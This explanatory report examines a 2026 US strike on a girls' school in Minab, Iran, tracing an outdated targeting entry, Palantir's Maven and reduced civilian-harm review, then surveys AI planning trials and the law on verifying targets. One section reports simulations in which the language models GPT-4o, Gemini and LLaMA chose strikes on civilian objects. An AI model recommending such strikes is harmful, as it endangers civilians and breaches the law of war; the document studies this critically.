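Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day, including 22 in the city of Lamerd. That leaves at least 156 for Minab. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* describes the 22 as killed or injured. If some of those 22 survived, the figure for Minab would be higher.

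Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more, and in May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put it at about 180. Many of these numbers originated with Iranian officials, and there is no final count.

### A school on a military list

The building was originally part of the Guards' base. Just Security, a website on law and security, uses New York Times reporting and satellite images to date its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. In those years the Iranians put up a fence, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. A Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the wall to 2015. Commercial satellite images show the dividing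 walls and entrances in place by 2017, and one from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and rows for pupils to line up in. The school had also had an online presence for years.

The Philadelphia Inquirer adds that the school may still have had links to the Guards' navy. Such links could help explain why the school was still labelled as military, but they would not make it a lawful target. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

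The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the US armed forces. According to Just Security, the agency gave US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, target coding that still marked the building as part of the base.

At least one analyst had noticed that the site was changing. Bloomberg's sources say the analyst made notes about the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. An officer who opened the target's entry more than six years later would not have seen these notes. It isn't publicly known whether the analyst recognised the building as a school, or whether it was anyone's job to copy such notes into the main database.

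### From the list to the launch

In the last days of February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. Negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, so Centcom had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the assault.

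The Guards' navy, which can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list and judging how well each target served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes. These times measure how long it took to prepare the list, not how long any reviewer spent on the school.

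A proposed target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders before it reaches a launch crew. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military classification remained high throughout. That confidence would have affected the other checks too, because a lawyer who believes a building belongs to a navy will ask whether the strike might harm people in nearby houses, and staff estimating civilian deaths will not count pupils inside the building.

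Specialists in civilian harm mitigation did not review the site. The Pentagon has not said which officer approved the strike.

The missiles appear to have gone where the planners sent them. Weapons experts identified a Tomahawk in a video broadcast by an Iranian news agency, PBS News Hour reports, and Iranian state media released photographs of what appeared to be its fragments. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force sergeant who had led targeting cells, told the programme that a satellite image showed six precise strikes inside the compound and that the damage looked deliberately targeted. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates staff have loaded into it, so the launch crew would not normally see the building.

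The public evidence is strongest at the two ends of this sequence, and unnamed officials are the main source for what happened in between.

| Part of the sequence | What is public | What depends on unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Satellite images show walls, entrances and a play area | The targeting database still listed it as military |
| The 2019 remarks | Nothing | An analyst recorded the changes in an unconnected system |
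| The timetable | US forces struck over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Staff had too little time to finalise targets |
| Maven | Commanders said they used AI tools in the campaign | The site went through Maven, and some staff expected it to flag old data |
| Civilian harm review | Official documents record the programme's decline | Nobody from the team reviewed the site |
| The launch | Video and photographs point to a Tomahawk | Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible |

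### The team that shrank from ten to one

The Biden administration built up the Pentagon's civilian harm staff after a US drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. A plan issued a year later set out 133 actions under 11 objectives. It included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where Bryant became a senior adviser, according to ProPublica. It also revived training for "red teams", groups that challenge a plan's assumptions, partly so that forces would misidentify fewer targets.

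By the time of the strike, most of the staff working on civilian harm had gone. Reader Supported News' *Pete Hegseth's Hostility to Battlefield Restraint* says they numbered nearly 200 at their peak, and Bloomberg's sources say cuts under the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, left fewer than 20. A senators' letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) says that Joint Special Operations Command's entire civilian harm office was closed, specialists were removed from the teams that develop targets, and Centcom's team fell from ten people to one full-time employee. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, says, citing The Economist, that Centcom's team was cut by less, to one-third of its earlier size. The two figures may come from different dates or count part-time staff differently.

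The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, completed an evaluation of the programme on 13 May, about ten weeks after the strike. The evaluation examined how well the armed forces had carried out the 2022 plan and was not an inquiry into Minab. By February 2025 the armed forces had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. They had not fully completed any by the deadline that September.

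The programme had problems before the cuts. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. In February 2025, the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Army secretary each proposed abolishing the protection centre or greatly reducing it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the programme had been shrinking for more than a year. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a shared database of civilian harm incidents. One command had given up most of its civilian harm staff and duties by March 2025.

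Bloomberg's sources and the senators blame Hegseth for the cuts, but the DoD Inspector General found no announced decision that he would have to explain. Offices acted on a proposal as if he had approved it. The law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run the centre, and the Inspector General warned that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy. Officials at the military commands and the Joint Staff, the headquarters staff of the chiefs of the armed forces, warned that the staff cuts reduced what commanders knew about the battlefield and made civilian casualties more likely.

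The Inspector General asked the policy office for a plan to comply with the law, and asked the Joint Staff for sample guidance and training that the commands could use. Both agreed only in part, and neither recommendation was resolved. The policy chief said reviews were under way and rejected the need for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff said the department still met its legal duties.

The 2022 plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the words officers use to express certainty. The DoD Inspector General concluded that the Joint Staff's work on this did not meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disputed this conclusion. The finding bears directly on what reportedly happened at Minab, because without a shared vocabulary "high confidence" can mean that somebody has checked a building recently or only that nobody has questioned its entry.

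It is uncertain whether the old team would have saved the school. If Centcom had three days to review 1,000 targets, ten specialists working 12 hours a day would have had about 22 minutes for each target, and one specialist would have had about two. Twenty-two minutes is long enough to look at a recent image showing the playground. But the team's review was customary rather than required, and Bloomberg's sources say planners also decided not to involve the team, so a bigger one would have helped only if someone had sent it the file.

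### An inquiry without a published report

The first official findings became public through leaks. On 11 March The Intercept reported, citing two US officials, that a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States carried out the strike. President Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame. In June he said that "nobody" had purposely attacked the school, and on 14 July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

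Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, ordered the full inquiry into the strike, which his own command had carried out. The Pentagon said it had passed the work to an unnamed general from outside Centcom. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end". But Egypt Independent reported that, according to lawmakers, the general had submitted a first version in April and Centcom had held it since. An outside investigator gives less protection against a conflict of interest if the command under investigation can delay the result.

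The Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. More than 120 days after the attack, when the government had still not directly accepted blame, the Associated Press published its own reconstruction, which The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

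In October, people familiar with the discussions said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. No release had been reported by early December.

Congress was considering laws to force publication. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could delay that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished. Democrats take control in January and can then open their own investigations, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump denies reported plan to sack ‘bad ass’ Hegseth as defense secretary*.

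Cooper has promised transparency about Minab, but his command has shown less interest in other reported harm. The Contrarian's *Civilian Deaths Still Shadow Precision Warfare* reports that he told a Senate hearing Centcom had one active investigation into civilian casualties after more than 13,600 strikes. When senators asked about public reports of damage to 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities, he said the military had "no way" to corroborate them and acknowledged that it had not investigated the incidents.

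### What the UN mission concluded

On 17 September, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from a strike on the base next door.

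The mission found that the planners were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which it considered worse than negligence. The missiles were aimed at the school building, but the mission did not find that the planners knew it was a school. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, goes further than the mission did and takes its findings to mean that the US intentionally targeted a school building.

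According to The Straits Times, the mission also found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account does not include this. Both accounts could be true, since planners might have taken the building from an old list and then given it priority because of the intelligence about the commander. But if that intelligence was decisive, the old database entry explains less of the strike. The Pentagon's report might show how much the intelligence mattered.

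The White House accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission's report is not legally binding, though courts could eventually use its evidence.

### The database, the deadline and the software

Most explanations start with the outdated database entry. The former officials who told Albergotti that humans were to blame are probably right that this target came from an old list. But any list compiled over decades will contain mistakes, and a review is supposed to find them before a strike.

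The deadline helps to explain why the last reviews failed. A planner who has to finalise 1,000 targets in a few days has little time to question an entry that everyone else accepts. Supporters of a large opening attack can argue that surprise saves lives, because an enemy with time to respond will fire back. That is a good reason to hurry with a mobile missile launcher, but a building that has stood in the same place for decades will still be there a day later, so Centcom could have postponed the entries it had not checked recently. The deadline also can't explain why the label stayed wrong between 2017 and early 2026, when nobody was preparing this assault.

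Maven's role is the most disputed. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used it to identify the school as a target, according to UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*. Bloomberg's account suggests that the software did not discover the site, which already had a military classification when staff entered it into Maven, but that the site came out of Maven as a recommended target for the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

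Inquiry officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If officers took the lack of a warning to mean that the data were sound, they made an error of omission, which the experiments on civilians and cadets did not measure. An officer who makes that error may not notice that they are relying on the machine.

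Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand what the tools do differently from how the contract describes it. Some Palantir employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so officers could have asked them what Maven checked.

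Palantir's defence answers the charge that Maven failed to do what the company had agreed it would do, but not the charge that officers stopped checking because they wrongly thought Maven was doing it for them. The second charge also needs better evidence, because Bloomberg's sources describe the expectations of "some" staff and have not said whether those people handled the Minab file or skipped a check they would otherwise have made.

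The published accounts are consistent with Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision to shoot, because people reviewed and approved the target. They had the authority to reject it but lacked the one fact that would have made them do so. Their approval therefore did little to meet the standard of meaningful human control.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

No AI system was involved when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. The military's database still listed the embassy at its old address, so staff who searched it for sensitive buildings near the coordinates found nothing wrong, and each later review relied on the one before.

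This is known as circular validation. Reviewers appear to confirm a fact several times, but they are all relying on the same source or on each other's approvals. For example, a target might have an outdated label that each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing. If each consults a different source, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five miss the mistake is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. If the last four simply accept the file that the first reviewer passed, the chance is 50 per cent, and adding more reviewers who do the same does not reduce it.

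In an invented example, a list of 1,000 targets includes ten outdated labels. Independent reviewers would let through an average of 0.3 of these mistakes, compared with five if they all relied on the first reviewer. The example shows why the number of people who approved the Minab target is little evidence of how carefully anyone had checked it.

In both cases somebody in the US government, the State Department in 1999 and the analyst in 2019, had information that could have prevented the strike. But in Belgrade the planners wanted to hit another building and got its position wrong, whereas in Minab they hit the building they had chosen but were wrong about what it was. Checking the coordinates would have exposed only the Belgrade mistake.

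The Belgrade bombing shows that outdated data and reviews that depend on each other can cause such a disaster without AI. They might have been enough at Minab too, but the comparison doesn't rule out that Maven made a difference. The CIA's mistake concerned a single target that the agency itself had proposed, whereas Centcom was preparing more than 1,000 at once. If software lets a staff process many more entries from an old database, more of the mistakes already in it will reach a commander, even if the software adds none. A staff working by hand might have run out of time and dropped the Minab site, or it might have kept the site and looked at it even less carefully.

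Investigators could narrow this down with records of what Maven displayed about the site, which images reviewers opened and how long they spent on them. They would also need to compare how often reviewers caught outdated entries before and after Centcom adopted the software. They cannot calculate an error rate from one strike. Dividing the one case under investigation by 13,600 strikes gives 0.007 per cent, but this figure is meaningless if the military has not investigated the other reported cases.

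The two administrations also responded differently. In July 1999, less than three months after the bombing, CIA director George Tenet publicly explained the Belgrade failures to a congressional committee. His testimony let people outside the government see which checks had failed, though it did not fix every database.

### The checks added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon has published no test results, so it is unclear how many outdated entries the functions find or miss.

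The added checks suggest that Palantir could have built something similar earlier, though nobody has shown that the Pentagon had asked for it. The checks could be valuable if they compare a target's label with a recent image, because the walls and the playground at Minab were visible from space. They would be less useful if they only compared entries copied from the same database, because Maven would still depend on the first reviewer having been right.

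They may also encourage the expectation that caused concern, that Maven will warn officers about old data. Officers who expected this before the strike were mistaken, but they would now be partly right, and users of a system that catches most outdated entries have more reason to stop looking for the rest. Centcom could reduce this danger by requiring that, before a target goes forward, a named analyst record the date of the newest image they have examined. The software also cannot compare a target with intelligence it does not receive, and it is not publicly known whether anyone has connected the system that held the 2019 remarks to the targeting database.

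## Language models in staff planning and crisis simulations

Maven helps a staff prepare individual strikes, but armed forces are also testing whether AI can help plan whole operations by working out what an order requires, proposing ways to carry it out and drafting instructions for the units involved. In a US Air Force trial in 2025, the best AI tool produced plans in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97 per cent of them workable. Military staff took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were judged workable. However, the software was given a clearly defined problem and carefully prepared data, which a commander in war may not have.

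### The seven steps of a plan

The US Army's planning procedure, the military decision-making process, has seven steps. A language model can draft text for all of them, because staff officers spend much of their time reading and writing documents.

| Step | What people do | What a language model could draft |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Collect the order, maps and reports, and divide up the time available | A summary of the order and a timetable |
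| Mission analysis | Work out what the order requires, what limits apply and what nobody yet knows | Lists of tasks, limits and missing information |
| Course of action development | Devise several ways to carry out the mission | Outline plans |
| Course of action analysis | Play each plan against likely enemy reactions | Possible enemy moves and their effects |
| Comparison | Judge the plans against agreed criteria | A table of strengths and weaknesses |
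| Approval | The commander chooses, changes or rejects a plan | A briefing, but not the decision |
| Orders production | Write the orders and send them to the units | Draft orders |

A mistake in an early step of planning affects all the later ones. Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and the mission analysis does not mention that the only bridge cannot carry tanks. A model may then draft three courses of action that all use the bridge. Comparing them will not reveal the problem, because all three share it. An engineer who knows the bridge could point out the problem if they see the plan in time.

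The Pentagon is already paying for software that would cover most of these steps. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, which Scale AI is developing with Microsoft and the weapons maker Anduril. Its language models are meant to draft plans and orders and to war-game courses of action automatically, at first for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

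### Replacing Napoleon's staff

Benjamin Jensen, a scholar of international relations and a US Army reserve officer, wants to use language models to shrink the staff. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), he argues that Napoleon would still recognise the structure of a modern headquarters. As war spread to the air, space and information networks, armies added people to handle each, and the larger staffs became harder to coordinate and easier to attack. Command posts give off strong radio signals, and Jensen warns that a headquarters that stays in one place can be destroyed, as Russian ones were at the so-called Graveyard of Command Posts in Ukraine.

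He proposes small teams working with AI agents, here meaning programs that use a language model to pursue a goal with some independence. The agents would combine intelligence reports, keep estimates up to date and draft plans. Officers would spend less time on PowerPoint slides and more on asking what could go wrong.

Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, work out three versions:

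- In the Networked Staff, each section, such as intelligence or logistics, has its own agent, and officers review what the agents produce. It could fail if the links between the agents break.
- In the Relational Staff, competing groups of agents each run a whole planning cycle within seconds, and the commander chooses between their plans. It depends heavily on a commander with enough experience to ask the right questions.
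- In the Adaptive Staff, a few officers draft plans with a planning agent, while other agents keep correcting the drafts as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change. The plan is never finished.

The report favours the Adaptive Staff, which scored highest in three scenarios drawn from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile bombardment and an island landing. Experienced officers helped to develop and criticise the designs in three workshops, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave the scores. Language models were therefore rating ways to organise people around language models, and the ranking does not show that a headquarters would plan better with the new design. Jensen and Strohmeyer want years of experiments, with evaluators from outside the armed forces.

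*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* was written by people with some interest in its findings. According to its summary page, the Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, which is developing Thunderforge.

Jensen acknowledges that general-purpose models contain more knowledge of pop culture than of war, and that many users rely on a model instead of thinking for themselves. The report adds that agents could work against each other and that dependence on AI gives an opponent more to attack. It therefore calls for officers who can check an agent's recommendations and take over when the network fails.

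That last safeguard is hard to combine with a small staff. If a headquarters cuts its planners from 30 to five, only five people are left to do the work by hand when an enemy jams the network, and they may be out of practice. Officers learn to recognise a bad plan partly by writing plans as juniors, and agents would take over much of that work. Patriot crews had similar difficulty taking over from a machine they had mostly been watching.

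### The Air Force trials

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each trial, programmers spent about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Crews first worked through simulated problems without the tools, and the Air Force compared their results with those the crews or the software produced later.

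The first trial, in April 2025, dealt with the narrow question of what can and may be done about a given object, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that average decision time fell to a seventh. The second trial dealt with choosing a weapon for each target, and the third with building a complete course of action, including refuelling, jamming and other support. In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in a larger trial called MASH, and it held another DASH trial that July.

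| Trial | Speed | Quality of the output |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025: possible actions | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid solutions, with errors on a par with humans |
| July 2025: matching weapons to targets | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy on a par with humans; 70% valid in one case |
| September 2025: courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% workable, humans 48% |
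| May 2026: all three tasks linked | Five or six taskings in the time of one, by one captain's account | No share of workable plans announced |
| July 2026: actions and courses of action | No figure announced | No figure announced |

Some of this software may not use language models. The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, has discussed the risk that language models invent facts, which suggests that some of the tools used them. But the Air Force has not named the companies in the third trial.

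### Options that do not work

The two official accounts of the second trial differ in tone. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) emphasises that the tools produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with similar accuracy. Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, told reporters that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example that the software could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud.

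Both accounts could be accurate if people also made many mistakes. But software that is as accurate as people and produces far more options will also produce far more bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, as in the case the department mentions, about 90 of the 300 would not work. A person who spent 30 seconds on each option would need two and a half hours to check all 300, whereas a human crew had written three options in 16 minutes. In practice, an officer would look only at the few options the software ranked highest and would have to trust the ranking.

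Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like the one involving the infrared weapon take more expertise to catch than absurd ones. Claude blamed the errors on the short programming time and expected later versions to do better. He still wanted a human to check whether each plan would work and to make the decision.

### What 97 per cent measures

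The third trial seems to justify his optimism about later versions. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, confirms both figures and quotes Ohlund as saying that his team saw no invented facts. But the figures compare the best tool, at 97 per cent, with human performance in general, at 48 per cent. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew, which would allow a fairer comparison.

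The Air Force has also not announced how many operators took part or how many plans they wrote. If they wrote 25, then 12 were workable, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 30 and 67 per cent. The operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain, and seven teams built tools. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself. It has not said in its published accounts whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software, or what a plan had to do to count as workable.

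Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). His team deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship, and an hour to solve them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including spreadsheets showing how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. The operators forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools retained it all. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written parts so that its software could read them.

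The software's memory is an advantage, since a staff in wartime also has too much to read. But the trial did not fully test the weakness that Claude had described. The simulation could not handle weather properly, so the organisers announced closed airfields and delays themselves. A tool could therefore score 97 per cent even if it could not reliably choose the right sensor for a cloudy day.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan, and errors can accumulate across those steps. If software got each step right 97 per cent of the time, the errors were unrelated and nobody caught any, about 67 per cent of plans would be free of errors (0.97¹³). For the three tasks that MASH linked, the figure would be 91 per cent.

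MASH could have shown whether errors build up in this way. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley reports one captain's estimate that his team went from completing one tasking every 50 to 60 minutes to completing five or six in the same time. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions, but he gave no error rate.

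The July 2026 trial appears to have been harder. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes its task as building tools that recommend actions against targets and rapidly generate courses of action. In the same article, Henley says the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while the crews were working. Ohlund said the programme was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Evaluators will find it much harder to give a percentage score for those problems, because two competent officers may disagree about which plan is workable.

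### Ninety simulated crises

Drinkall tested whether the language models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 would choose unlawful targets. The models played nations in 90 simulated crises across three regions and chose from a catalogue of actions over several turns. Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids under the principle of distinction. He also scored strikes for expected civilian casualties, using a measure adapted from one that armed forces use in planning.

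All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so an army's choice between these two models could change the number of such strikes almost fourfold. The average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing each model with a single question about one strike would not have shown this increase.

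These are general-purpose models, and developers have since released newer ones. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use will behave, but the results are relevant to some real products. The Pentagon had cleared GPT-4o for classified work, and Scale AI built Defense Llama, which drafts courses of action, on a model from the same family as the worst performer. The adaptation might have made the model more or less likely to choose civilian targets. The army could find out by running the same test on the adapted version before using it.

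In the simulations, a model playing a nation selects from actions written by a researcher, with no lawyer to object, no superior to refuse permission and no lives at stake. The results therefore do not show what a commander would do, and a commander who receives the same proposal can reject it. They still matter for decision support because they show that a model's suggestions may include unlawful strikes. If a tool offers ten courses of action and nine depend on hitting a power station, the commander may come to see that as the normal way to carry out the mission.

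### A problem that keeps changing

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay gives a broader reason to doubt that success in a trial will carry over to war. He argues that AI has succeeded in business because institutions there provide what it needs, including plentiful data, many opportunities to train software, and laws that make other people's behaviour fairly predictable. But wars are rare, information in them is poor, and the enemy has good reason to behave in ways nobody has recorded.

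Lindsay discusses the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1980s plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on it. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, that the enemy could change both on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software normally becomes reliable because people keep repairing it, and Parnas recalled programmers flying out to Navy ships by helicopter to do so. A missile war would be over in 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for such repairs.

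The Air Force trials provided almost everything that Lindsay thinks automation needs. The organisers defined the problem, supplied the data and stated the commander's intent. In MASH, the programmers sat directly behind the operators and fixed the tools during the trial. A score of 97 per cent under those conditions is therefore consistent with his argument, but it is weak evidence of how the tools would perform in a headquarters with wrong data and programmers in another country.

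Lindsay also criticises the common assumption that machines simply replace people. When something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it often become more valuable, as cheap bread increases the demand for butter and jam. This suggests that as machines make predictions easier to produce, human judgment should become more valuable in planning, because somebody still has to decide which outcomes matter.

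Take an invented choice between two plans to capture a bridge. Plan A has a 90 per cent chance of success and would cost an expected 40 lives. Plan B has a 70 per cent chance and would cost 10. Plan A therefore costs 30 more lives for an extra 20 percentage points. If *V* is the number of lives that capturing the bridge is worth, Plan A is better only when

0.9*V* − 40 > 0.7*V* − 10, which means *V* > 150.

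Software may be able to estimate the chances and casualties, and it can certainly do the sum, but it cannot establish whether the bridge is worth 150 lives. That depends on the purpose of the wider operation, and may change overnight if peace talks begin or another unit finds a crossing upstream. Better software does not remove this choice, and offering 300 plans instead of three creates many more like it.

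### The case for planning with AI first

Jensen's side has good replies. Much of planning is well defined even in war, such as working out how far a truck can go on a tank of fuel and which aircraft are fit to fly. Human staffs also cope badly when a problem changes, and in the third trial more than half of their plans failed. The Adaptive Staff is designed for a changing war, since its agents keep revising the plan. A smaller headquarters may also survive longer, and the quality of a plan does not matter if the staff is killed before finishing it.

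Competition with China adds pressure. According to Drinkall, China has made AI in military planning a national priority. Jensen and Strohmeyer interpret Chinese doctrine as aiming to gain an information advantage and then paralyse American decision-making through cyberattacks, jamming and long-range strikes. They conclude that US staffs must be faster and more dispersed. But the same doctrine is a reason to worry about their proposal, since the agents and the data they use would be obvious targets for an opponent trying to disrupt decisions.

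Lindsay's article has also held up only in part. He joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, but by 2026 US forces were using Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. One of those targets, however, was the school in Minab, whose database entry did not reflect changes to the building. An Adaptive Staff would have had the same problem, because agents can revise a plan only if somebody has entered the change in a system they can read.

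Both sides want people to judge what the software proposes, but they disagree about how many people that takes. Jensen expects agents to let a much smaller staff do the job, whereas Lindsay expects automated systems to create administrative work that armies will struggle to manage. Armies could test these predictions by recording how quickly a plan is produced and how many hours people spend preparing data, checking plans and repairing software.

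### Authority moving up and down

Planning software could strengthen either senior commanders or junior officers. A general who once needed a large staff to plan for a division could use AI agents to plan for each of its platoons as well. The same software could let a lieutenant generate and compare courses of action without help from headquarters, instead of waiting for orders.

Ohlund's description of his programme fits the first possibility. He said an air battle manager has no authority to order an attack in space or cyberspace, but prepares the options for a general who does. "We want the computers to do that work," he said. The general would then receive better options sooner, but the battle manager would lose the discretion to choose which options the general sees.

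In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "human in the loop" for a person who helps to create the decision, and "human on the loop" for one who receives ranked recommendations from a computer and "will then just make some final decisions". The Dutch student grants officer of the early 1980s went through much the same change from the first role to the second. The Air Force has mapped more than 50 decision points to work out where each arrangement belongs. Military Strategy Magazine reports speculation that the change could go further, until commanders become the agents of AI systems.

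Others see the software as a way to give junior soldiers more freedom. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, from the US Army War College's press, illustrates modern mission command with a scene in which a Ukrainian soldier named Shevchenko receives a single alert about an armoured column three kilometres away. The AI suggests it may be an artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike without seeing the full reports, while analysts at headquarters continue to study the rest of the battlefield.

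Shevchenko acts quickly and without waiting for detailed orders, but somebody else decided which alerts and reports would reach him. If the filter leaves out a message that refugees are using the same road, he won't know to ask. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the situation well enough to depart from the plan, and a soldier who sees only one alert may be free to act without knowing enough to disagree.

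An article in War on the Rocks applies mission command to AI agents. Its author, who has run a group of agents as a hobby since 2023, wants the armed forces to treat agents as subordinates, test them on real missions and let units control the models they use. Giving an agent an aim and leaving the method open resembles mission command, except that an army cannot discipline an agent for ignoring the aim, as it can an officer. The author accepts that humans must take responsibility for the risk, which leaves the commander answerable for agents that may produce plans faster than anyone can read them.

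Whether authority moves up or down the chain of command will depend partly on permissions that look like technical settings. With the same software, a headquarters can let a platoon leader see the reports behind an alert, change the criteria for the next one and reject a recommended plan without explaining why to a superior, or it can keep all three powers for itself.

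## Who sets the limits and who answers for the decision

No treaty deals specifically with software that recommends targets. Officers who use it must obey the general law of war, which changes slowly, and their own government's policies, which a minister can rewrite in a day. Suppliers can add limits through their contracts. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon litigated in two courts after the company refused to drop two such limits.

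### The duty to verify a target

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this duty as customary law, which binds every state. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also directs commanders to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

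An officer may treat a software recommendation as evidence but is still responsible for verifying it. How much checking that requires depends on how much time the officer has and what other information is available. A crew facing an incoming missile may have only the information on the screen, while a staff planning to bomb a building that has stood for decades can check a recent image of it.

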